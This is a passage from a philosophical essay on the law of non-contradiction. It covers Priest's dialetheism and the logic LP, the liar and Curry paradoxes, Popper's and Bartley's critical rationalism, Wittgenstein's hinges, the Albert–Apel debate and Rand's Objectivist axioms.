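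- A ∨ B is true if at least one of them is true, and false if both are false.

When A is both true and false, these rules make ¬A both true and false as well. The table gives the results for non-contradiction.

| A | ¬A | A ∧ ¬A | ¬(A ∧ ¬A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | false only | true only |
| both | both | both | both |
| false only | true only | false only | true only |

A statement is valid in LP if its value is always "true only" or "both". The last column meets this condition, so "not both A and not-A" is valid in LP. LP has the same valid statements as classical logic, including identity and excluded middle. Priest accepts every instance of non-contradiction but holds that some instances are also false, because he thinks all contradictions are false and some are also true.

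LP differs from classical logic in its rules of inference. An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Let A be both true and false, and let B be false only, like "Paris is in Peru". The arrow is the material conditional, so "if A then B" means "not-A or B".

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| A | both |
| ¬A | both |
| B | false only |
| A ∨ B | both |
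| A → B | both |

Explosion fails because A and ¬A are at least true and B is not. The faulty step is line 4, which infers B from A ∨ B and ¬A, both of which are also at least true. Modus ponens fails in the same way, because A and A → B are at least true and B is not.

LP therefore separates the law of modus ponens from the rule. The statement "if P and (if P then Q), then Q" is valid in LP, but the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q is not. A person who reasons by LP resembles Carroll's Tortoise, who accepted everything Achilles wrote down and still did not draw the conclusion. Unlike the Tortoise, she can explain her refusal, because the inference fails only when P is both true and false. The premises do entail "either Q, or P and not-P", so she can infer Q whenever she has good reason to rule out the second possibility.

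*Free of Detachment* (Beall 2013) discusses the common objection that modus ponens for the material conditional is central to our theoretical work. One answer is that people seldom use "if" in this sense. Read as a material conditional, "if Paris is in Peru, then 91 is prime" is true merely because Paris is not in Peru, which is not what anyone ordinarily means. Priest adds to his logic a different conditional that obeys modus ponens, but such a conditional brings a paradox of its own.

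### The liar, and why Priest accepts it

Priest and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" in 1981 for the view that some contradictions are true. Dialetheists typically accept only a few special contradictions, unlike trivialists, who hold that everything is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) describes paradoxes of self-reference as probably the main argument for the view. The best known is the liar paradox, which concerns a sentence L defined as "L is false".

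1. L is either true or false.
2. If L is true, then things are as L describes them, so L is false.
3. If L is false, then things are again as L describes them, so L is true.
4. Either way, L is both true and false.

Many philosophers reject step 1 and hold that L is neither true nor false. But the sentence M, "M is not true", causes trouble for them. If M is true, then it is not true. If M is false, or neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what M says, so it is true. If someone proposes a fourth category for M, the same problem arises for a sentence that says it is false, neither true nor false, or in the fourth category.

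The logician Alfred Tarski avoided the liar paradox in formal languages by requiring that the truth of sentences in one language be discussed only in another, richer language. He thought this solution did not apply to natural languages, and English does seem to have one word "true" for all its sentences. Priest accepts both the reasoning behind the paradox and the contradiction that results. The reasoning relies on the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them, which few people doubt.

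This is a serious argument, since every consistent solution has drawbacks. But it is not compelling, because we often reject premises that lead to a contradiction even when we cannot tell which premise is at fault. Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, shows that dialetheists sometimes have to do something similar. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then everything is true".

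1. If C is true, then things are as C describes them. So if C is true, then if C is true, everything is true.
2. So if C is true, everything is true.
3. But that is C itself, so C is true.
4. So everything is true, by modus ponens from 2 and 3.

Priest cannot accept this conclusion without becoming a trivialist. He usually rejects step 2, which turns "if P, then if P then Q" into "if P then Q". The philosopher Laura Goodship has recommended giving up modus ponens instead. Either way, a dialetheist rejects a plausible rule because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion, as the critic does with the liar. Curry's paradox counts against Priest's claim that accepting contradictions gives a uniform solution to the paradoxes.

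Priest's other examples are easier to answer. A person leaving a room seems, at one instant, to be both inside and not inside. Suppose one law recognises a marriage by a ship's captain only if the ship was in open water throughout the ceremony, while another requires only that the ceremony began there. A couple whose ship left open water during the ceremony would be both married and not married. Aristotle's usual reply is to add a qualification, for instance that the couple are married under one law and not under the other. It is much harder to find a respect in which the liar sentence is true and another in which it is false.

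### Speaking meaningfully while denying the principle

Priest (2006), in *Aristotle on the Law of Non-Contradiction*, criticises Aristotle's arguments and later commentators' interpretations of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds that they often confuse dialetheism with trivialism. Aristotle's refutation then works at most against someone who accepts everything.

A dialetheist can meet Aristotle's demand to mean something by a word. She may mean "two-footed animal" by "human being", and agree that Socrates is one and a wall is not. A trivialist has a harder time. If he says that something is a human being, he must add that it is also a wall, so his words do not help anyone tell one thing from another.

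The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that a meaningful sentence must rule something out, and that a sentence that does not rule out its own negation rules out nothing. The second claim does not follow, because "L is false" may fail to rule out "L is true" while still ruling out many other things. The first claim is doubtful too, because "Everything is true" implies every sentence and so rules none out, but we understand it well enough to reject it.

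A more basic complaint is that Priest has changed the meaning of "not". Quine had said that if we decreed both a statement and its denial to be true, "¬" would no longer stand for denial. Priest replies that there are several theories of negation, and the question is which one fits "not" in ordinary language. In LP, "not" still exchanges truth and falsity. A critic may insist that ¬A is true only when A is not true, so that if A and ¬A were both true, A would be both true and not true. But calling this impossible assumes the principle of non-contradiction.

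Some philosophers still defend Aristotle's refutation. Simionato (2024), in *How to Defend the Law of Non-Contradiction without Incurring the Dialetheist's Charge*, argues that on at least one reading the refutation might not be viciously question-begging. A successful defence would also have to show that no contradiction is true, since dialetheists already agree that most are not true.

### Disagreement and rejection

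If Ana says that the match is off and a dialetheist replies that it is not off, he may not be disagreeing with her. The philosopher Terence Parsons pointed out in 1990 that "he might very well agree with you after all", because he might think that both statements are true. Saying "that is not true" wouldn't show that he disagrees either, since he may also think that some statements are both true and not true.

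Priest answers that rejecting a statement is different from accepting its negation. To reject P is to refuse to believe it, and people express this by denying P. Frege held that to deny P is simply to assert not-P, but the liar sentence L is a case where someone can do one without the other. Priest accepts "L is not true" without rejecting "L is true", because he believes both. Someone who thinks that L is neither true nor false does the reverse, rejecting L without accepting not-L. So the distinction is also useful to philosophers who do not believe in true contradictions. The dialetheist can use it to disagree with Ana by denying that the match is off.

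He could also say "if the match is off, then everything is true". This rules out the match being off, but it is far too strong. For example, Alice may not have had spaghetti for dinner, but if she had, it would not follow that everything is true.

Priest's answer works only if rejecting a statement excludes accepting it. If a person could do both at once, Ana would still not know whether the dialetheist disagreed with her. So Priest seems to need a principle about attitudes that resembles Aristotle's claim about belief, though it does not imply that no contradiction is true. David Ripley has suggested that dialetheists should sometimes assert and deny the same thing, while granting that this is incoherent. It is an open question how they could allow this in a few cases without losing coherence everywhere.

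Another objection is that if people may accept contradictions, nobody ever has to give up a belief, because someone who believes P can respond to any argument for not-P by accepting both P and not-P. A dialetheist replies that each contradiction needs its own evidence. An argument that the liar sentence is both true and false gives us no reason to think that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia. When critics ask Priest for a criterion that separates true contradictions from the others, he replies that they themselves believe some statements and not others without a general criterion of truth.

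### David Lewis declines to argue

The American philosopher David Lewis refused Beall and Priest's invitation to contribute to their volume on non-contradiction, in a 1999 letter that the editors later printed in the book. He wrote that a debate needs common ground, and that nobody can fairly use a disputed principle as common ground. He thought the principles that both sides accept are "so very much less certain than non-contradiction itself" that it hardly matters whether a defence based on them would succeed.

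Like Aristotle, Lewis thinks that no premise is firmer than the principle of non-contradiction, but he does not offer a refutation. If he is right, a person can be justified in rejecting the liar argument without knowing which step is wrong, because she is surer that its conclusion is false than that all its steps are sound. This is a reasonable response to a paradox. It will not persuade Priest, who is surer of the steps, and Łukasiewicz would add that people have been certain of falsehoods. But that warning applies equally to the principle about truth on which the liar argument relies.

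In a second letter, written in 2001, Lewis objected more specifically that he understood what it would be to stop rejecting suppositions because they lead to contradictions, but not what it would be to reject them for that reason only some of the time. A dialetheist can reply that true contradictions are rare, so a contradiction is strong evidence against whatever leads to it. This would be enough for daily life and most of science, but it would be a considerable loss in mathematics, where a proof by contradiction would make its conclusion only probable unless we could also rule out a true contradiction in that area.

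### Is the principle undeniable?

People can believe contradictions. Leech (2015), in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, argues that we often recognise our own logical mistakes and correct them by reasoning, which we could not do if a mistaken thought were not a thought at all. She concludes that the laws of logic do not describe how everyone must think. She still holds that some logical principles are beyond rational doubt, drawing on Bob Hale's argument that understanding a logical word partly consists in accepting simple inferences that use it. Someone who rejected those inferences would only show that he had misunderstood the word. But Priest accepts much of what logicians say about "not", including every instance of ¬(A ∧ ¬A). To show that he misunderstands the word, a critic has to show that its meaning rules out A and ¬A both being true, which is the point in dispute.

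Priest accepts the law of non-contradiction even though he claims to deny it, as an Aristotelian might point out. This does not refute him, because in his logic the law is compatible with some true contradictions, and he also accepts the negations of some of its instances.

It seems undeniable that anyone who wants to tell us something has to reject some statements, but this is weaker than non-contradiction. Even this won't force a trivialist, who accepts every statement, to change his mind, since he agrees with every objection to his view and still keeps it. To show that non-contradiction itself is undeniable, a philosopher would have to show that whoever denies it relies on it for every statement. Priest relies on something like it when he makes a claim and expects us not to take him as rejecting that claim. But he can do so while holding that the liar sentence is both true and false.

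## Reason as a commitment: Popper, Wittgenstein, Bartley, Albert and Apel, from 1945

Someone who ignores arguments is as hard to persuade as a trivialist, and Karl Popper thought such people were politically dangerous. Popper, a philosopher of science, had left Austria the year before the Nazis took it over. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he defended democracy against the thinkers he blamed for totalitarianism. Near the end he asked why anyone should side with reason at all, and concluded that reasoning cannot settle the question.

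### Popper's faith in reason

Popper first describes an "uncritical" rationalist, who accepts nothing that argument or experience cannot support. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, gives an example from the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Popper's argument against this attitude runs:

1. The uncritical rationalist discards every assumption that neither argument nor experience can support.
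2. Arguments and evidence count only for someone who has already decided to let them count, so they cannot support that decision.
3. So by her own rule the uncritical rationalist should discard her rule.

Popper adds that the demand to begin without assumptions is itself a very large assumption. Kogawara (2011) explains that we cannot meet this demand, because every argument already uses a language and a logic.

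Popper recommends replacing uncritical rationalism with "critical" rationalism, which admits that it starts from an "irrational faith in reason". He uses "reason" to mean an attitude to other people more than a set of rules, and sums up that attitude as "I may be wrong and you may be right". He thinks the choice to adopt this attitude is a moral one. If people stop trying to settle disputes by argument, he expects them to settle them by force. He says that studying these consequences lets us choose with open eyes, but that we still have to decide by our conscience.

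Step 2 is true if it is about persuasion, but Popper's conclusion that the rationalist has no support for her attitude either is about justification. Someone who does pay attention to arguments might have good arguments for continuing to do so, though they would be circular. The philosopher of education Harvey Siegel also objects that Popper himself gives reasons for choosing critical rationalism, namely the consequences of rejecting it. Fennell (2003), in *Can Rationality Justify Itself?*, replies on Popper's behalf that a person can give reasons while admitting that the authority of those reasons rests on faith.

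The word "irrational" is also doubtful. Popper allows that people may adopt the rationalist attitude unconsciously, as a habit or a way of behaving. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper calls adopting it irrational only because he recognises nothing between what we can demonstrate and what is arbitrary. A child who learns to answer when someone asks "why?" has neither proved that she should nor made a leap of faith.

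### Bartley and the "you too" problem

William Warren Bartley, a student of Popper's, came to the problem from the philosophy of religion. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) he observed that Popper had given religious believers an excuse, which Bartley called the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too":

1. Logic limits rationality, so everyone has to make some irrational commitment.
2. So the Christian, or anyone else, has a right to make whatever commitment he pleases.
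3. So nobody has a right to criticise him for making it.

If a rationalist objects that Christianity rests on faith, the Christian can answer that rationalism does too.

Step 2 does not clearly follow from step 1. Agassi (2012) points out in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* that even if everyone needs a starting point, it does not follow that any starting point will do. Popper's starting point at least lets a person discover that she is wrong about other things. The believer can reply that this is an advantage only to someone who already values reason, so Bartley preferred to remove step 1.

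Bartley avoids the problem by no longer asking for justification. A rationalist, he argues, may hold any position without supporting it, as long as she keeps it open to criticism and gives it up if the criticism succeeds. This also applies to rationalism itself. We cannot justify the rule that we may accept only what we can justify, so it fails its own test. The rule that we must keep everything open to criticism can pass its own test, because we can keep that rule open to criticism too. Bartley compares the rationalist to a democracy, which can vote to abolish itself. She could in principle be argued out of her rationalism, and she protects no belief by an appeal to faith, so the Christian cannot say "you too". Bartley first called this view comprehensively critical rationalism and later pancritical rationalism.

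The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists four checks that Bartley proposed for any idea: whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, whether it is internally consistent, whether anyone has refuted it, and whether it agrees with science. The consistency check uses the principle of non-contradiction.

Agassi thinks Bartley proved against Popper that rationalism need not be an exception once we lower the standard of rationality from proof to criticism. Antoni Diller, in *Pancritical rationalism* (2015), disagrees. He notes that Popper had already written in 1945 that any assumption can in principle be criticised, and that Popper's decision was a moral one, to take other people's arguments seriously. Bartley was content for someone to adopt his view by an arbitrary method such as tossing yarrow stalks. Diller has a point about what Popper valued, but the believer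 can still answer "you too" if he makes a different moral decision.

### Watkins and Post

John Watkins, another of Popper's followers, attacked Bartley's view in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969) as a dogma that could not be defeated. If nobody finds a good criticism of it, it survives, and if somebody does, that shows it was open to criticism, as Bartley claimed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a view is still wrong if someone finds a good criticism of it. Bartley requires a rational position to be open to criticism, but that openness is not a reason to keep a position that has been refuted.

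John Post found a harder problem, which Bartley set out in the 1984 edition of his book. Let A be the statement "all positions are open to criticism", and let B be "A is open to criticism".

1. A is itself a position, so A implies B.
2. Suppose someone shows that B is false. Since A implies B, she has also shown that A is false.
3. But to show that A is false is to criticise A, so A is open to criticism, and B is true.
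4. So nobody can show that B is false. B is not open to criticism, and therefore A is false.

This resembles the liar paradox but is less serious, because it depends on what "open to criticism" means. Taliga points out that someone can argue that B is false and fail. So if a position is open to criticism whenever someone could argue against it, step 4 does not follow. Taliga proposes that a position is open to criticism if we can draw consequences from it and compare them with something we value.

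Cíntora accepts that this removes the paradox but thinks it counts too many people as rational. A creationist who reads Genesis literally could listen to every objection and answer each with a new hypothesis. He values agreement with the text most, so by his own values he has survived severe criticism. If he counts as rational, the word no longer separates Popper's scientist from the people Popper was worried about. Bartley's defenders therefore have to say which criticisms ought to count, and saying only that everything is open to criticism does not settle that.

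Bruce Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, objects to the comparison with democracy. He supposes that a critic argues a rationalist out of her rationalism. She should accept this criticism only provisionally, like every other, but once she has given up the critical attitude, she has no reason to reconsider it. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a democracy that votes itself out of existence was still a democracy until then, even though it cannot reverse the vote by voting.

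### Can we criticise logic by using logic?

Bartley conceded that a critic needs some logic to find fault with a theory, just as Quine's chemist needs it to test one. He called this logic an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. A person can give up arguing, and logic with it, but she cannot use argument to revise the logic that argument needs. Cíntora infers that principles such as non-contradiction and modus ponens resemble dogmas, because we can neither justify nor criticise them without arguing in a circle.

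David Miller, a former assistant of Popper's, denies that criticism has this limit. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) he distinguishes assuming a claim in order to support it, which proves nothing, from assuming a claim in order to refute it, which is a normal way to argue. So if we use a rule to find a counterexample to the same rule, the circularity does no harm. Take the bad rule of the man who sees a wet street and infers that it rained. From "if P then Q" and "Q" he infers P. Miller turns the rule on itself, in an argument that we can illustrate with the number 7:

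1. 7 is odd.
2. If 7 is not odd, then 7 is odd. (With the material conditional this is true, because 7 is odd.)
3. So 7 is not odd, by the bad rule.

The premises are true and the conclusion is false. Miller can even use the bad rule to work out that line 2 is true and line 3 is false, so using the rule is enough to refute it.

This answers Cíntora for most rules. Like Hume's rebel, the critic may use an authority he intends to overthrow. But Miller admits that his derivation shows only that if the rule is valid, then it is not valid. To conclude that it is not valid, we need another rule, that whatever implies its own denial is false. The critic needs that rule even when he is attacking it. Similarly, deriving a contradiction from the principle of non-contradiction would count against it only if contradictions are a sign of error. So Bartley's invitation to criticise means little for the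 few principles we use to judge whether a criticism has succeeded.

### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already described beliefs that people neither justify nor seriously question, but he did not think that people hold them by faith or as conjectures. He wrote the notes in *On Certainty* in the year and a half before he died in 1951, and his editors published them in 1969. In them he responds to G. E. Moore, who had tried to answer scepticism by listing things he knew, such as that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before he was born.

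Wittgenstein agrees that Moore could not seriously doubt these things but thinks "I know" is the wrong way to put it. When a person claims to know something, we can ask how she knows, and she should be able to offer something more certain than the claim. Moore can't do this, because he is already as certain that he has two hands as he is of any evidence for it. Wittgenstein thinks we take such propositions for granted when we investigate others. A historian checks whether a story about Napoleon is true without checking whether the earth existed in Napoleon's time, and if she doubted that the earth existed then, she would have no reason to trust her documents either. Wittgenstein compares these propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. He thinks nobody can doubt everything, because doubting one thing requires taking others for granted.

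Wittgenstein says that this kind of certainty lies beyond being justified or unjustified. Reasons end in the way we act, not in propositions that strike us as self-evident. Ryle drew a similar lesson from Carroll's Tortoise, who needed to infer something rather than accept one more statement. Wittgenstein's view differs from Popper's, because nobody decides to believe that the earth is old. Children swallow such beliefs along with what they learn, and may never put them into words.

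Most of Wittgenstein's hinges are about ordinary facts, and he thinks they can change. He compares them to a river bed, which guides the water and slowly shifts. One of his examples of something certain was that nobody had ever been to the moon. The notes came out in the year of the first landing, so a proposition can serve as a hinge and later become false. Wittgenstein also considers someone who thinks all our calculations are uncertain. We might call this person mad, but Wittgenstein wonders whether we could call him mistaken, or only say that he reacts differently from us.

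This brings back the "you too" problem. Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and asks whether we can call them wrong without using our practice to attack theirs. At the end of reasons, he says, comes persuasion, as when missionaries convert people. The worry is serious for physics but less so for basic logic. People who consult an oracle still have to infer "we should go" from "if the oracle says go, we should go" and "the oracle says go". Their hinges about where to look for answers differ from ours, but they use modus ponens once they have an answer.

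### Albert and Apel

In Germany this became a dispute about whether philosophy can find final foundations. Hans Albert, who had adopted Popper's views, used the trilemma in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) against every attempt at certain justification. He concluded that we should give up the search for certainty and treat all our beliefs as open to criticism, as Bartley had proposed. He conceded that he could not be certain that such justification is impossible, and said he would give up this claim if anyone produced one.

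Karl-Otto Apel, a philosopher from Frankfurt, tried to produce one in an essay of the mid-1970s. He used the idea of a performative contradiction, a clash between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it takes for granted. "It is raining and it is not raining" is an ordinary contradiction, because its two halves conflict. "I do not exist" contains no such conflict, and it could have been true. But a person has to exist to assert it, so he cannot assert it truly. Apel drew on the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who had explained Descartes's certainty of his own existence in this way in 1962. Apel's argument runs:

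1. The trilemma applies if to ground a statement is always to derive it from other statements.
2. But arguing is also something that people do, and it has conditions. A person who argues takes it that her words mean something, that she is putting her claim forward as true, and that other people could assess it.
3. If she disputes one of these conditions, she relies on it in doing so, which is a performative contradiction.
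4. If she tries to prove it, she relies on it again, so her proof is circular.
5. Whatever meets both tests is something that she must already have accepted in order to argue. It is therefore finally grounded.

Apel thus treats the failure of proof as a mark of a foundation, whereas Albert had treated it as a defect. He also thinks that Albert, by arguing, has accepted these conditions. He further objects, much as Post does, that if everything is open to doubt, so is this claim itself, and then it is unclear what the critic is maintaining.

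In *Transcendental Reveries*, his 1975 reply, Albert denied that Apel had escaped the trilemma. He argued that it was never limited to deduction and also covers transcendental arguments. In his view, declaring that reasons stop at the conditions of argument is just another way of breaking off justification. Apel also needs reasons for claiming that something is a condition of argument, and those reasons may be mistaken. Apel's side answered that anyone who corrects such a mistake does so by arguing, and so relies on the conditions again. That seems right, but it shows only that argument has some conditions, not that Apel's list of them is correct.

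The law of non-contradiction is a good test of Apel's method. Apel can show that Priest must rule some things out in order to argue, but Priest can grant this and still hold that a few contradictions are true. So what anyone who argues must accept may be weaker than the law Apel's method was meant to secure.

Fennell's dispute with Siegel is about a similar step. Siegel argues that anyone who seriously asks "why be rational?" is asking for a reason, and so already accepts the authority of reasons, which makes rationality self-justifying. Fennell agrees that the sceptic who argues against reason commits a performative contradiction, but replies that this shows only that reason can defeat any attack that uses reasons, and gives reason no independent support. He is right about that, but he also claims that a good argument has no force until somebody recognises it, which confuses justification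 with persuasion. A doctor's evidence that a drug is poisonous is a good reason not to take it even if all her patients ignore her.

### Habermas's weaker version

Jürgen Habermas, Apel's colleague in Frankfurt, adopted the method in a 1983 essay but gave up the claim to a final foundation. He agrees that performative contradictions reveal what people take for granted when they argue. In one of his examples, a speaker says he finally "convinced" someone by lying, when he should say "persuaded" or "tricked". But Habermas compares the philosopher to a linguist who writes down the grammar that native speakers already follow. The linguist's description is a hypothesis to check against cases, even though the speakers may be sure of their practice. Among the rules he borrows from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy is that no speaker may contradict himself. This rule applies to people who argue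 and leaves open whether the world contains a contradiction.

Like Aristotle, who compared such a person to a plant, Habermas also considers a sceptic who refuses to argue. He replies that even a sceptic who leaves the seminar still lives an everyday life in which people make claims on one another and answer for them, and that he could escape it only through suicide or severe mental illness. Habermas therefore claims that we have no alternative to these presuppositions, and he thinks ethics loses nothing if that is all philosophy can show. James Tully, as Cornelissen reports, draws on Wittgenstein to object that Habermas still expects agreement to rest in the end on reasons that people can state, since giving reasons is itself a practice that includes ways of acting that are neither true nor false.

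### Six ways of assuming reason

All six philosophers think we have to take reason for granted, but they do not mean the same thing by it.

| | What we take for granted | Can we give it up? | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | that argument and experience count | yes, by a moral decision | no, we take it on faith |
| Bartley | the logic that criticism needs | yes, if we also give up arguing | no, and it need not be |
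| Wittgenstein | the hinges of our practices | not at will, though some shift over time | neither justified nor unjustified |
| Albert | whatever we are not questioning at present | yes, any of it, if we find something better | no, it is provisional |
| Apel | the conditions of argument | not while we argue | yes, finally |
| Habermas | the conditions of argument and everyday communication | we have no alternative | unavoidable, but our account of it may be wrong |

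Popper's version is the most exposed to Sextus's mode of hypothesis because it rests on a choice. Wittgenstein's hinges are not chosen, so that objection does not apply to them, though he offers no ground for thinking them true. Only Apel claims to have a justification, and it depends on inferring "this is grounded" from "we must accept this in order to argue", an inference Albert rejects.

It is also doubtful that anyone could choose logic in the way Popper describes. He asks us to consider what would happen if we gave up argument, and then to consult our conscience. A person who does this reasons that giving up argument would lead to violence, which she will not accept, so she will not give up argument. She has used a rule of inference to make the decision that was supposed to come before reasoning. Popper's faith in reason may explain why she listens to people who disagree with her, a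 real choice that many people do not make, but it cannot explain why she accepts modus ponens. Agassi thinks people are to some degree rational by nature, just as they can see, and that they use the methods they have to find better ones. If so, nobody has ever had to choose whether to reason.

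## The Objectivist account: Rand, Branden and Peikoff, from 1957

The novelist Ayn Rand held that a rationalist starts from what she perceives, not from an act of faith, as Popper thought. Rand set out her philosophy, Objectivism, in *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), a novel about inventors, artists and industrialists who go on strike against a society that exploits them. Its three parts are titled "Non-Contradiction", "Either-Or" and "A Is A", and in one of the last scenes a pirate who once studied philosophy reads Aristotle on the firmest principle. Rand returned to the subject in 1966, in a chapter on what she called axiomatic concepts. Her associate Nathaniel Branden extended the account in an essay of 1963, as did her heir, the philosopher Leonard Peikoff, in *Objectivism: The Philosophy of Ayn Rand* (1991).

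### Existence, consciousness and identity

John Galt, the leader of the strike, explains the axioms in a long speech. In the passages that the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Axioms* reprints, he defines an axiom as a statement that identifies the base of all knowledge, and that every other statement contains whether or not the speaker notices. He adds that an axiom's opponents have to accept it and use it in any attempt to deny it. Rand has three axioms:

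- Existence: existence exists, or what is, is.
- Consciousness: someone is aware of what exists.
- Identity: whatever exists is something in particular, or A is A.

Galt says that anyone who grasps the first axiom also grasps that she is conscious. He then argues that consciousness depends on existence:

1. To be conscious is to be conscious of something.
2. So if nothing existed, nobody could be conscious.
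3. Nor could anyone be conscious only of her own consciousness, because she had to be aware of something else before she could recognise her awareness as awareness.

This reverses Descartes's order, since he was sure of his own thinking before he was sure of anything outside it. In Rand's view, a person who knows that she is thinking has already been aware of something besides her thoughts. Kant, whom Rand counted among the enemies of reason, had argued for a similar conclusion from our awareness of the order of our experiences.

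In *Existence, Consciousness, and Identity as the Basic Axioms*, an excerpt from his book, Peikoff introduces the first axiom by pointing to a table, then to a person sitting at it, then to everything else in the room, and saying of each that it *is*. "Existence" is his collective noun for everything there is. The axiom does not specify what kinds of things exist. Peikoff puts it first because nobody can ask what exists, or how we know about it, unless something exists and they have grasped that it does.

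The axiom of identity adds that each thing has a definite nature. Galt's example, which the philosopher Pigliucci (2010) quotes, is that a leaf "cannot be all red and green at the same time", or freeze and burn at once. So Rand's "A is A" means that the leaf has some features and that these exclude others, as well as that a leaf is a leaf. Galt credits Aristotle with the formula and offers to complete it with "Existence is Identity, Consciousness is Identification." In other words, to exist is to be something in particular, and to be aware of a thing is to be aware of what it is.

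A child learns the three axioms in stages. In *Causality as a Corollary of Identity*, Peikoff reports Rand's suggestion that the first sensation contains "existence" implicitly, while identity and then consciousness take months. In *Existence as Possessing Primacy Over Consciousness*, he explains that a baby gets its first inkling of consciousness by discovering that the visible world disappears when it closes its eyes and comes back when it opens them. Rand can still call all three axioms basic for adults, because no adult can know anything in words without relying on all of them.

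### Axiomatic concepts

In *Axiomatic Concepts* (1966), a chapter of *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*, Rand argues that axioms, which philosophers usually think of as self-evident statements, cannot be the starting point because statements consist of concepts. Axioms must therefore rest on axiomatic concepts, the first of which are "existence", "identity" and "consciousness". She defines an axiomatic concept as the identification of a primary fact of reality, which nobody can break into parts or reduce to other facts. Such a fact is implicit in all knowledge. We perceive or experience it directly, it needs no proof, and all proofs rest on it.

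Rand says these concepts are peculiar in that we perceive their content directly but grasp it conceptually. An infant who sees a table is aware of something that exists and is what it is, but has no words or thoughts about existence. Rand calls this implicit knowledge, material that the mind holds passively until it learns to attend to it. She imagines an animal's awareness, put into words, as a series of disconnected moments, such as "here now table", "here now tree" and "here now I see". A human turns the same material into "the table exists", "the tree exists" and "I am conscious".

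Concepts of this kind do not fit Rand's general theory of how people form concepts. On that theory, a child forms the concept "plate" by noticing how plates differ from bowls and cups, then treating all plates as one kind regardless of their exact sizes and shapes. Rand calls this second step measurement-omission. To form the concept "length", we compare pencils and fingers and leave out how long each one is, while keeping the idea that each must have some length. But we cannot form "existence" by contrasting existing things with another group, because there is no other group. The only contrast is with nothing, and Rand thinks we understand "nothing" only through particular things that have gone or are missing.

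Rand therefore describes a special kind of abstraction, which picks out "a basic fact from all facts". The concepts "existence" and "identity" cover every thing, attribute, action and event, past, present or future, and "consciousness" covers every state of awareness. When we form these concepts, we leave out all the measurements of these things and the time at which we were aware of them. That is why a person can think of the table as existing yesterday and tomorrow, while the animal in Rand's example has only "here now table".

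If an infant already has all this implicitly, why does anyone need to make it explicit? Lennox notes that Rand asks this before she recommends the axioms, just as in ethics she asks whether human beings need values before asking which ones. She answers that people can make kinds of mistakes in their thinking that animals can't. An animal takes what it sees as given and cannot conceive of an alternative, but a person can build theories unconnected to anything real, and so needs reminders of where thinking starts. Rand sums up the reminder as "something exists of which I am conscious; I must discover its identity".

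This is also why the axioms sound empty. Rand says that we can put an axiomatic concept into a statement only by repeating it, as in "existence exists", "consciousness is conscious" and "A is A". Each repetition emphasizes a fact without adding to it. Lennox recalls his five-year-old daughter saying in the car that a tree is a tree. He answered that a car is a car, she said that a house is a house, and after about a minute of this she smiled and said that everything is just what it is. He thought she had made the principle of identity explicit for the first time.

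Rand's account avoids the difficulty of learning the law of non-contradiction by induction. People don't have to collect cases, because their first awareness of one thing already contains the fact the law describes, and later experience only enables them to state it. But her account also requires that perceiving one table is enough to know something about everything, which her critics doubt.

### How the laws of logic follow

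Rand's list does not include non-contradiction or excluded middle, although she named two parts of her novel after them. In remarks that Lennox quotes from a workshop on her theory of knowledge, she called them "only corollary restatements" of the law of identity. She said they are valuable as guidelines but mean the same thing.

Galt's example of the leaf suggests how. If the leaf has a definite nature, either it is red all over or it is not. It can't be both, by the law of non-contradiction, and it can't be neither, by the law of excluded middle. A leaf that was both, or neither, would be nothing in particular, and Rand holds that whatever exists is something in particular.

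The other two laws follow if "identity" means having a nature that excludes its opposite. They do not both follow from the formula A = A alone, since Priest accepts that everything is itself and also accepts a few contradictions. So Rand's meaning of identity already includes the exclusion, which a person who doubts non-contradiction will also doubt.

Rand defines logic as "the art of noncontradictory identification". The laws are about things, but logic is a method, and only a being that can make mistakes needs one. On this view, the world contains no contradictions, so a person who finds one among her beliefs knows she has made a mistake. Peikoff therefore says she should relate each new idea to what she already believes, and resolve any contradiction by rejecting the idea or amending her earlier views. *OPAR, Chapter Four* (Saum, 1992), a summary of part of Peikoff's book, quotes him as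 adding that the process must start from observed fact, and that deriving a conclusion from arbitrary premises is not logic. Most logicians would disagree, since they study what follows from premises whatever their source. But the requirement matters to the Objectivist account because it makes observation part of logic from the beginning.

Rand's axioms include no rules of inference. Someone who accepts "if it is raining the match is off" and "it is raining", but denies that the match is off, contradicts herself, so the law of non-contradiction seems to give her a reason to infer by modus ponens. But seeing that these three beliefs conflict takes much the same step as modus ponens. Carroll's point about laws and rules therefore applies to Rand's axioms too, unless the ability to see such conflicts is part of understanding the axioms.

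### Validation without proof

Objectivists avoid the circularity problem by denying that proof is the only way to validate a claim. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Validation* (1986) defines validation as any process of relating mental contents to the facts of reality. One kind is proof, in which we derive a conclusion from things we already know. Another is direct perception, which is how we validate axioms. If Ana wants to know whether there is a table in the next room, she can infer it from the sound of cutlery or go and look. If she looks, she uses no premises that she could be asked to defend.

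Galt thinks that the demand for a proof of existence makes no sense. He says that someone who makes it is asking for existence to be proved by means of non-existence. The reasoning behind this odd phrase seems to be:

1. A proof derives its conclusion from earlier knowledge.
2. Earlier knowledge is some conscious person's knowledge of something that exists.
3. So every proof already relies on existence and consciousness.
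4. A proof of either that did not rely on them would have to begin with nothing, in the mind of nobody.

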